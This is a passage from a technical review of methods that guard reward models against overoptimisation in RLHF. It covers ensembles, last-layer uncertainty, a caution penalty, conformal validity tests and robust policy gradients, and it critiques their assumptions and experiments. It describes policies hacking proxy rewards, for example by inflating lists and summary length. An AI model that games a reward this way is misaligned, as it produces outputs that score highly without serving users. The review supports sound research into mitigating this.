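where M is λI plus the sum of e·eᵀ over every response in the comparisons. As in the linear case, the penalty is larger for responses unlike those in the data. It is also cheap, because a developer needs to invert M only once.

The linear ellipsoid, however, uses differences between compared responses, while M uses the responses themselves. Suppose a feature is 1 for formal answers and 0 for casual ones, and all 1,000 comparisons are between two formal answers. These comparisons contain no information about whether formality is good, so with λ = 1, the width for a change from casual to formal should be 1, but Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 0.022. Their proof relies on a result for data in which each response has its own label, which comparisons do not provide.

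The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network. The true reward is then linear in the embedding, apart from a remainder due to the layers below. Zhang and colleagues bound the remainder by a constant, which they leave out of the penalty because it is the same for all responses. But the remainder itself can differ between responses, so the range without this constant can be too narrow.

In a real network, the embedding may omit something relevant. If an off-topic answer has the same embedding as a good one, it gets the same score and the same width, and more comparisons of similar responses shrink that width. Training can also change the embedding. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the whole network, so the labels shape the features as well as the final weights. Computing M afterwards treats those features as known in advance, so it ignores the uncertainty about them.

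In practice, the radius b is tuned. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b², and chose the one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest validation reward. The largest b they tried was therefore about 3.9, whereas the linear theory would require about 610 with 4,096 features, reward differences of up to 2 and a universal constant of 1. If the compared responses are closely matched, a b of 3.9 is roughly two standard errors for a single response chosen in advance. But a policy favours responses with high scores, which are often overestimates.

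Zhang and colleagues tested the measure with gold reward models of 13 billion parameters and proxies of 7 billion. During PPO training without a KL penalty, the last-layer width grew as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models followed this gap less closely, especially on Reddit summaries. This shows that the width contains information about reward error, but not that the range is valid, since a width ten times too small would have the same correlation with the error.

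They also trained policies on human preferences, using the width in a max–min objective that subtracts the reward of good reference responses. On 100 summaries, their method beat PPO 75% of the time and lost 18%. Against a version of PPO that also used the reference responses, it won 55% and lost 39%. Much of the original lead therefore probably came from those responses.

### Taking the lowest score of several models

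Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean score;
- the lowest score;
- the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The lowest score is a valid lower bound on a response's true reward if at least one model does not overestimate that response. Suppose each of the five models is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a response, independently of the others. All five then overestimate one response in 32, or about 390 of the 12,500 candidates that Coste and colleagues drew in their largest best-of-n test. If the errors are instead normally distributed and half of their variance is common to all models, the rate rises to one in six with five models and is still one in 101 with 100 models.

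The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxy models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward under best-of-n by about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented any decline in gold reward, but using the mean did not when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

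The five models differed only in the random starting values of their output layers and the order of the training data, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training, not chance in which labels the developer collected. In the opening example, C won three of four comparisons by chance. The maximum-likelihood scores are unique, so every model trained to convergence would give C a score of 1.10. The variance penalty would be zero, and ranking by the lowest score across models would still put C first. Training each model on a different resample of the data would reveal some of this error, but Coste and colleagues used all the data for every model because smaller datasets gave worse reward models.

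### Why ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not end it

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two models with different pretraining gave the highest score to different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue.

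Eisenstein and colleagues first had to deal with the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in the reward for each prompt. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 5 and 7. The lowest score for each response comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. The researchers added a small penalty to training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

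With best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat those of the initial policy in 85.3% of comparisons on average, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining. In these tests, taking the mean of the members' rewards usually worked about as well as combining them with more conservative rules, which suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging out errors rather than from pessimism.

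Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score still fell in some runs, most often with single models and least often with the pretraining ensembles. Scores from a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more of this decline. Some errors persisted because every ensemble member shared them. When the team trained a dialogue policy, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers.

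Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well where the data are ambiguous about the ranking, but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate similarly. They warn that dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, may have the same weakness.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for the mean of k independently sampled reward models. As k grows, the true reward of the best KL-penalised policy for this mean approaches that of the best policy for the models' expected reward, at a rate of 1/√k. If the expected reward equals the true reward, the ensemble recovers the ideal policy. Otherwise, the models' shared bias remains however many models the developer adds. When the models share a dataset, the expected reward also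 contains the errors caused by that dataset, such as C's score of 1.10.

The rate omits a constant that can reach e^(2R/β)/β for rewards of size at most R, which is about 5 billion when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The paper includes no ensemble experiments.

### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses one network with three output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this design reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes other ways to use fewer resources, including training several small sets of added weights, each with its own output layer. These methods save memory by sharing most of the network, so an error in the shared part affects every member of the ensemble.

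Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues proposed for reward models in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned models to form one network. Its score is exactly the mean of the models' scores when rewards are linear in fixed features, and approximately the mean for neural networks that remain close to a common starting point. The developer needs to run only one model, but a single score provides no measure of disagreement and no lower bound. Models with different pretraining made the better ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, but they are hard to average because their parameters do not correspond.

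### Caution, a penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid training a second reward model. They adapt an idea from exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for visiting situations that a predictor network handles badly. Their method, called caution, turns the bonus into a penalty:

1. Freeze the reward model and take the output of one of its inner layers, T(x, y), as a target.
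2. Train a smaller network, P, to predict this target on responses that the language model generates. This needs no human labels.
3. For a new prompt, draw N candidates and select the one with the highest value of r̂(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The idea is that P predicts the target accurately for familiar responses and badly for unusual ones.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested it on new problems of the same kind, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The language model had 3 billion parameters, and N went up to 512. The table shows each method's highest accuracy over all N, followed by its accuracy at N = 512.

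| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but on the other two datasets, selecting responses without using the reward worked better. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly by favouring typical responses, which are more often correct, rather than by measuring the error in the reward.

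Formatting probably explains part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt specified that the final answer should follow a row of hash signs, and in the paper's examples caution rejects long responses that omit them. Most BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below chance, which suggests that many selected answers were in the wrong format.

The size of the penalty also depends on how good the predictor is. Larger predictors halved the prediction error but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones). Yu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor becomes accurate on unusual responses too. A perfect predictor would give no penalty, however wrong the reward model was. When the team used a random network's features as the target instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

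### What the caution theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector of d normally distributed features, and the true reward is linear and depends only on a k-dimensional subspace V. The learned reward is correct within V but also rewards something outside it. If the spurious part of the learned reward has s times the standard deviation of the true part, best-of-N loses a fraction

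1 − 1/√(1 + s²)

of the true reward of the best candidate. That reward grows like √(log N), so the loss does too. The loss from caution stays below a limit that does not depend on N, so caution eventually wins.

The proof for linear networks shows why prediction error can measure distance from V. The target and the predictor start with different random weights. Training on responses inside V corrects the predictor there but leaves its weights for other directions unchanged. Its error on a response is then roughly proportional to that response's distance from V. For two-layer ReLU networks, a similar result holds up to constant factors if only the first layer is trained, the networks are wide enough, and the predictor matches the target exactly on V.

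In the linear case, the paper requires the number of outputs m to be large compared with k. This condition is not enough for every response, because if m is less than d − k, the error is zero in some directions outside V. Best-of-N is unlikely to find those directions by chance, but a policy trained against the penalty might.

The penalised score is a valid lower bound, up to a small error, if the learned reward is correct on V and λ is large enough to cover the error outside V. The bound fails when the reward model is inaccurate on familiar responses. If the language model often writes lists and the reward model scores them too highly, the predictor becomes accurate on lists, so the penalty does not correct the mistake.

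Yu and colleagues write that their setting is "not intended to represent a realistic model of language or reward modeling". It also differs from their experiments, where the same language model generated both the training responses and the candidates. In the theorem, the predictor trains only on responses inside V, while the candidates also vary outside it. A linear predictor trained on the theorem's candidates would learn the target everywhere, and the penalty would vanish.

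The advantage may also require a very large N. Suppose the true and spurious parts of the reward both have standard deviation 1. With 512 candidates, the candidate with the highest true reward averages 3.04, and the one best-of-N picks averages 2.15. If there is only one feature outside V, caution with an exact distance measure and λ = 1, the smallest value the proof allows, gets about 2.9. With 100 such features, of which only one affects the learned reward, it gets about 1.9, which is worse than best-of-N, because most of the penalty then comes from features that don't affect the learned reward.

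### Testing whether the stated range is valid

Some methods simply assume the link between uncertainty and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) assumes that the expected reward error is at most an increasing function of the disagreement among value networks and the disagreement among annotators. A shared error, such as the preference for lists, violates this assumption.

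Conformal prediction is more direct. It uses held-out examples with known scores to choose a range that contains, say, 90% of those scores. The guarantee extends to new examples from the same distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares conformal methods, ensembles and dropout on three preference datasets, and finds that existing methods usually help but not consistently. Its main measure is the prediction error on the half of the examples with the lowest uncertainty. This tests how well a method ranks examples by reliability, but not whether its ranges still hold after a policy is optimised for high scores.

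An uncertainty range that is correct before optimisation can be wrong afterwards. Suppose the true reward and the error in the learned reward are independent, each with standard deviation 1. A range of 1.64 on either side of the learned reward contains the true reward for 90% of the reference policy's responses, but for only about half of the responses that best-of-64 selects.

A test of validity should therefore use responses from the optimised policy:

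1. Choose the uncertainty method and its radius without looking at the true rewards used in the test.
2. Train policies with several strengths of optimisation.
3. On new prompts, measure the true reward of each policy's response relative to a baseline response.
4. Count how often this difference lies within the stated range, separately for each policy.

The test should also report the width of the range, since a wide enough range is always valid. A pessimistic regret bound only needs the lower limit to hold on average over the policy's responses, so a policy can pass this weaker test even if the limit fails for some responses. If a method claims 95% confidence, the developer must also repeat the test with fresh training data. Over 20 datasets, such a method should fail about once.

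A gold reward model makes the true reward available, but its scores can be compared with the proxy's only if both are on the same scale. Coste and colleagues labelled each pair by which response had the higher gold score, then flipped a quarter of the labels in the noisy version. The noisy labels therefore contain no information about the size of the difference, because the better response wins 75% of the time regardless. Zhang and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, then flipped 30% of them, which shrinks a true reward difference of 1 to about 0.37. Drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model without flipping any would avoid this problem.

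A developer can test the lower limits by asking human judges to compare the policy's responses with the baseline responses. If the limit for a pair is L, the policy's response should win with probability at least σ(L) under the Bradley–Terry model. The observed win rate should therefore be at least the average of σ(L), apart from sampling error. With 1,000 pairs and one label for each, the standard error of the win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. The test can miss errors that cancel across pairs, and it cannot detect mistakes that the judges share with the original annotators, such as a preference for confident answers.

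## Optimising neural policies against a robust reward

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a developer can find the best policy for a given objective exactly. In practice, gradient steps on a neural network only approximate it. Gradient methods are best understood theoretically for log-linear policies. Results for neural policies either require the network to stay close to a linear model or assume away the hardest parts of the problem.

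### A robust natural policy gradient

Mandal and colleagues follow their robust reward step with a policy step that guards against shifts in the prompts. Their policy maximises the average KL-penalised reward under the worst prompt distribution within total-variation distance ρ of the training distribution. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of b prompts and one response to each from the current policy.
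2. Find the prompt weights within distance ρ of equal weights that make the weighted penalised reward lowest.
3. Compute the gradient g of the penalised reward and the Fisher information matrix G, both with these weights.
4. Change the policy parameters θ by η · G⁻¹g, where η is the step size.

The Fisher matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the response probabilities. For a log-linear policy, it is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of this matrix gives the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps in directions that barely affect the policy's behaviour.

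Suppose the learned reward and the log-probabilities of the reference policy are linear in the policy's own features, with weights ω and θ_ref. The gradient is then G(ω − β(θ − θ_ref)). If G is invertible, it cancels, and each step becomes

θ_new = (1 − ηβ) · θ + ηβ · θ*, where θ* = θ_ref + ω/β.

With β = 0.1 and η = 1, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the best parameters, so 44 steps remove 99% of the initial distance.

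The adversary's weights also cancel, because the best penalised policy is best at each prompt separately and so is best for every mixture of prompts. The objective that is robust to prompt shift therefore has the same solution as the ordinary one whenever the policy class can express that policy.

The proof for the general log-linear case tracks a potential function,

Φ(π) = E[KL(π°(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

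where π° is the best robust policy in the class. Apart from error terms, each iteration multiplies Φ by at most 1 − ηβ · q_min, where q_min is the smallest weight the adversary gives any prompt in a batch. This is why the number of iterations grows only like log(1/ε). A small Φ then implies a small loss in robust value, of at most

2√2 · (r_max + 3βB²) · √((1 + 4ρ²/ν) · Φ).

Here r_max is the largest reward, B limits the length of θ, and ν is the smallest probability of any prompt. A loss of ε requires Φ to be of order ε². Sampling b prompts adds an error of order 1/√b to Φ, so b must be of order 1/ε⁴. By Theorem 2, the final policy reaches this loss after about log(1/ε) iterations and 1/ε⁴ samples.

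### The conditions of Theorem 2

One condition is overlap, which means the coverage coefficient of π° relative to the current policy must stay bounded throughout training. The limit B guarantees this for log-linear policies, but the bound can be as large as e^(4B), and B must be large for text policies. A log-linear policy gives no response more than e^(2B) times its probability under uniformly random text. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about e^1526 responses of 128 tokens, so a policy can give one of them a probability of even e^(−200) only if B is at least 663.

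The theorem also requires β to be below r_min/(8B²), where r_min is the lowest reward. With B = 663 and a lowest reward of 1, that limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the experiments used 0.02. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises the limit without changing the best policy. But raising it to 0.02 would require every reward to be at least about 70,000, and the required batch size grows with the sixth power of the largest reward.

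The smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix must stay above some σ > 0. If the feature vector has 4,096 entries and length at most 1, σ cannot exceed 1/4,096, and the batch size grows at least as fast as 1/σ². In a neural network whose output layer has its own weights, the matrix is exactly singular because adding the same vector to every token's output weights leaves all probabilities unchanged.

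Every prompt must also have a probability of at least ν. With 5,000 equally likely prompts and ρ = 0.1, the factor 1 + 4ρ²/ν is 201. The batch size grows with the square of this factor, which is about 40,000. There is no useful lower bound ν for open-ended prompts.

Another term is the error in fitting the penalised reward with the policy's gradient features. The robust step can help only when this error is positive. In the matching case above, the error is zero and the step has no effect.

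The condition on q_min is the hardest to meet. A total-variation adversary takes weight from the prompts where the policy does best, and once ρ reaches 1/b, where b is the batch size, it can reduce a prompt's weight to zero. The experiments used batches of eight per device, so this happens at ρ = 0.125, and q_min is zero for most of the radii tested.

This condition also undermines the stated rate. The b weights sum to one, so q_min is at most 1/b. The theorem requires b to be at least a constant times 1/(q_min² · ε⁴), which is at least the same constant times b²/ε⁴. No batch size satisfies this when ε is small. A proof that used b · q_min, the smallest ratio of a prompt's new weight to its old one, might avoid the problem for KL sets, where the adversary never reduces a prompt's weight to zero. Mandal and colleagues expect that χ² sets would allow a stronger result.

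### What the PPO experiments test

The experiments use PPO instead of the natural gradient and scale the reward by the adversary's weights. Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it on 5,000 prompts and tested how often the policy assigned the higher probability to the better of two responses. The table shows percentages, and the RewardBench figures come from single runs.

| Training | RewardBench | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
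|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 48.7 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 52.3 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 50.0 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 49.6 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 50.2 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 |

The largest gains on the two out-of-distribution tests were 1.2 points on HHH Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench, and most radii made little difference. On RewardBench, 3.0 of the 3.6 points gained at ρ = 0.1 came from a single mathematics subset, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy fell on all six programming subsets.

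Both mathematics scores are far below chance. The probability of a whole response tends to fall with its length, so the test may partly measure length or style. The test also does not measure the quality of the responses the policy writes. Each robust policy used a reward model trained with the same ρ, so the results do not separate the effect of the policy step from that of the reward step.

The gains look much larger with Mistral-7B-Instruct, but unstable training could explain the results as well as robustness could. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 57.4% on HHH Alignment and from 31.3% to 57.8% on MT-Bench. However, the standard run was below chance on both tests, and at ρ = 0.6 the robust run scored only 34.3% and 28.1%.

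The team's robust version of DPO gave more consistent gains. With Gemma at ρ = 0.8, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.6% on HHH Alignment and from 61.1% to 63.5% on MT-Bench. It also rose from 60.9% to 64.4% on data like the training set, so the benefit extended beyond shifted prompts.

### When every stationary point is optimal

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary policy training on n prompts with a known linear reward. The policies are proportional to π_ref · exp(⟨θ, φ⟩), so θ describes only the change from the reference policy and can be much smaller than in the calculation above.

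With β = 1, the gradient of the training objective is V(θ)(θ* − θ), where V(θ) is the average feature covariance over the training prompts. When the gradient is zero, θ can differ from θ* only in directions that do not affect the policy on those prompts. Every stationary point is therefore equally good on the training prompts, even though the objective is not concave. Li and colleagues note that this property does not imply the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which would also guarantee a large gradient far from the optimum.

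If the prompts cover every feature direction, finitely many are enough to recover θ* exactly. Otherwise, regret falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, if the uncovered part of every feature vector shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Matching that rate takes about n² steps of full gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring constants.

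Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free, but it contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of V. With k covered directions and features of length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most 1/k, so the bound is at least of order √(k/n). Simulations with 24 and 32 features agree with the 1/√n rate. Li and colleagues warn that the linear assumption could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors when preferences are nonlinear. Their analysis also takes the reward as known, so it leaves out the errors that robust methods are meant to handle.

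### Wide networks that stay near their initial weights

A neural network with weights W close to their initial values W₀ is nearly linear in those weights:

f(z; W) ≈ f(z; W₀) + ⟨∇f(z; W₀), W − W₀⟩.

The initial gradients act as fixed features. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for the other. As the network gets wider, each weight needs to move less to fit the data, and in the infinite-width limit the kernel stays constant during training.

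In *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2022) set out this construction for two-layer networks and use it to explore an environment before any reward is available. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², but it uses value iteration and does not involve human comparisons.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse policy optimisation with a reward learned from comparisons. Their reward, value function and policy are all two-layer ReLU networks of width m, in which each hidden unit outputs zero for negative inputs. Only the first layer is trained, and the analysis keeps the set of active units for each input as it was at the initial weights. The regret bound contains optimisation and sampling errors, a term for how well the value features transfer to the best policy,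 and a network approximation error that scales as m^(−1/16), so halving the approximation error requires a network 65,536 times as wide.

Wider networks also make the reward harder to learn in this bound, because it contains the curvature factor of the Bradley–Terry model and assumes a reward range that grows like √m. If the initial weight vectors have length 1 and each trajectory has one step, the number of comparisons must grow roughly like e^(4√m), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ for 256 hidden units. Qiu and colleagues initialise the units in pairs that cancel, so the network's output starts at zero and its range depends on how far the weights move. Using this initialisation here would probably remove the exponential dependence on width.

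One of the assumptions cannot hold as stated. It requires that, for any weight vector v, the probability of the inner product between v and an input's features being at most x in absolute value shrinks to zero as x does. This ensures that small weight changes switch few units on or off. But the assumption applies to trajectories from every fixed starting point, and the starting point itself always has positive probability. If v is orthogonal to the starting point's features, their inner product is zero, so the probability cannot shrink to zero. Averaging over a continuous distribution of starting points could fix this, but text is discrete. In their main experiments, Du and colleagues tested only the linear version of the method, on a problem with 22 states and five actions.

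More recent work relaxes the requirement of a fixed dataset. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant even when the training batches and targets change, and derive a formula for the learned values after any sequence of batches. In a grid puzzle, the training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. The analysis covers only Q-learning (which estimates the value of each action) in deterministic environments, not policy gradients or preference data.

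A constant kernel means the network does not learn new features. For these results to apply to a language model, its gradients on relevant prompts would have to stay almost the same throughout training. A developer could test this by comparing the kernel before and after fine-tuning, on responses from both the old and new policies. If the kernel changes substantially, the linear approximation no longer describes the trained model.

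### A global guarantee when the policy generates the data

*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) allows deeper networks and accounts for how the reward model determines which responses people compare. It treats training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a reward model, and the outer one is to find the reward model that best predicts comparisons between that policy's own responses.

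The outer gradient should include the effect of the reward on the best policy, but this effect is hard to compute. Gaur and colleagues avoid computing it directly by training two policies for each reward, one on the reward alone and one that also counts the outer objective with a small weight. The difference between their gradients gives the missing term.

The stated sample complexity is ε^(−7/2), where ε bounds the squared gap in the outer objective. Reaching a gap of δ therefore takes about δ^(−7) samples, or 10 million for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants. The bound also contains a term of order D⁷ · m^(−1/6) for value networks with D layers of width m. Even with two layers and a constant of 1, this term falls below 1 only when the width exceeds 4 trillion.

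The guarantee depends on several strong conditions:

- For the outer objective, the gap to the optimum is at most a constant times the gradient norm. This property is called weak gradient domination, and it rules out bad stationary points by assumption.
- The policy's Fisher matrix stays away from singular, and the networks approximate the required value functions well.
- The distance from a policy's parameters to the best ones is at most a constant times the gap in value.

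The last condition fails for ordinary neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the policy, so two sets of parameters can be equally good and far apart. Even with a unique best policy, the value gap near a smooth maximum shrinks with the square of the distance. A more plausible condition would use the square root of the gap and the distance to the nearest best parameter setting, though the rate would probably be slower.

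A small gap in the outer objective also does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose one of two responses wins 95% of comparisons, the reference policy is an even split, and the policy step uses a KL penalty with β = 1. Under the true reward, the policy gives the better response 95% of the time. Most pairs it generates are then identical, and the outer objective gives only half credit for those. The objective is highest for a reward model that understates the difference, because the policy then gives more varied responses, which are easier for the reward model to rank. That policy gives the better response only 79% of the time.

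### Non-convex objectives

Gradient ascent can stop at a poor solution even with one parameter, θ. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9, and a log-linear policy has a single feature with values 1, 0.5 and −1 for those responses. Starting from equal probabilities, a small increase in θ lowers the expected reward because it raises the probability of the second response as well as the first. Gradient ascent therefore lowers θ and approaches a reward of 0.9, although a large positive θ would earn nearly 1. The natural gradient has the same sign here, so following it leads to the same solution. The result of Li and colleagues does not apply because the reward is not linear in the feature.

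The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out suboptimal stationary points, but a developer has to show that it holds, and here it does not. A stronger KL penalty can leave only one stationary point. In the example, β = 0.6 does this, but the resulting policy earns only 0.66, barely more than the starting policy's 0.63. Adding features can bring the problem closer to the case where all stationary points are optimal, but the extra parameters take more data to learn. Training several times from different starting points may also find a better policy, but this is not guaranteed, and the compute required grows in proportion to the number of runs.

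### Parameters shared across prompts

The formula for minimax regret sets the response probabilities separately at each prompt. In a neural policy, an update for one prompt also affects others, and the tangent kernel measures how much. For example, in an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with only the first layer trained, the kernel between two unit-length inputs at an angle of 60° is one-third of the kernel between an input and itself. A step that raises the output for one input therefore raises the output for the other by a third as much, whether or not that improves the policy there.

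Suppose formal answers earn 1 and casual ones 0 on 80% of prompts, while the reverse holds on the rest. A policy that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt does best on average by always being formal, which earns 0.8. If an adversary can shift 40% of the prompt weight, this policy might earn only 0.4. A policy that chooses each style at random half the time earns 0.5 on average, however the adversary shifts the weight.

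Reweighting prompts, as Mandal and colleagues do, can find this compromise, but it reduces the average reward on the original prompts from 0.8 to 0.5. A policy that learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt would earn a reward of 1 on both without reweighting, but learning this requires enough examples of the rarer kind.

### Policy classes that miss the robust optimum

Robust policies often hedge by assigning specific probabilities to several responses. A network may be unable to produce those probabilities for every prompt, and a developer who always takes the model's most likely response removes the hedge.

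A developer can restore some of the missing options by training several policies and choosing one at random for each prompt. In the earlier example with possible rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), an equal mixture of "always first" and "always second" guarantees the same reward as an even split. The mixture's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the average of its members' divergences, so mixing does not raise the average penalty. Du and colleagues also return a random choice among the policies from different stages of training. Mixing requires storing and running several models, and it helps only if training finds policies that complement each other.

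### Data that move with the policy

As the policy changes, it produces responses on which the reward model may be inaccurate. Du and colleagues collect new comparisons in phases. In each phase, they sample trajectories from a mixture of all policies so far, compare them with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy, and refit the reward. Keeping older policies in the mixture preserves coverage of their behaviour. After each refit, the reward stays fixed for T policy updates, and the number of comparisons is only about 1/T of the total number of samples.

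That can still require many comparisons. The settings of the small experiment give 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons, or 75,000 in total, for 110 state-action pairs. The theory also assumes that comparisons with the baseline reveal errors in every relevant feature direction. A developer who cannot collect new labels can reweight the old ones, but large weights make the fitted reward noisy.

### Worst cases found only roughly

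In a max–min method, the adversary may miss the worst reward or distribution. Suppose that, for every policy, it finds a value within ε₁ of the true worst case, and that the trained policy is within ε₂ of the best against this adversary. The policy's true worst-case value is then within ε₁ + ε₂ of the best possible. However, gradient training of two neural networks does not guarantee a bound on either error.

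Mandal and colleagues compute the prompt weights exactly for each batch, but from a single sampled response per prompt. Their proof instead defines the weights by the policy's expected value at each prompt. The algorithm's adversary can therefore give a prompt more weight because its sampled response happened to receive a low reward, even if the prompt isn't difficult. Suppose eight prompts are equally easy and the sampled rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves weight from the response with the highest reward to the one with the lowest, and the estimated robust value is 0.28 too low on average. Sampling 16 responses per prompt reduces the bias to 0.07 but requires 16 times as much generation.

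Uncertainty sets with closed-form worst cases avoid the inner search, but they usually require fixed features or a simplified error budget. A developer can check the outer error by comparing the trained policy with one whose worst-case value is known, such as the reference policy in the correlated-proxy experiments.
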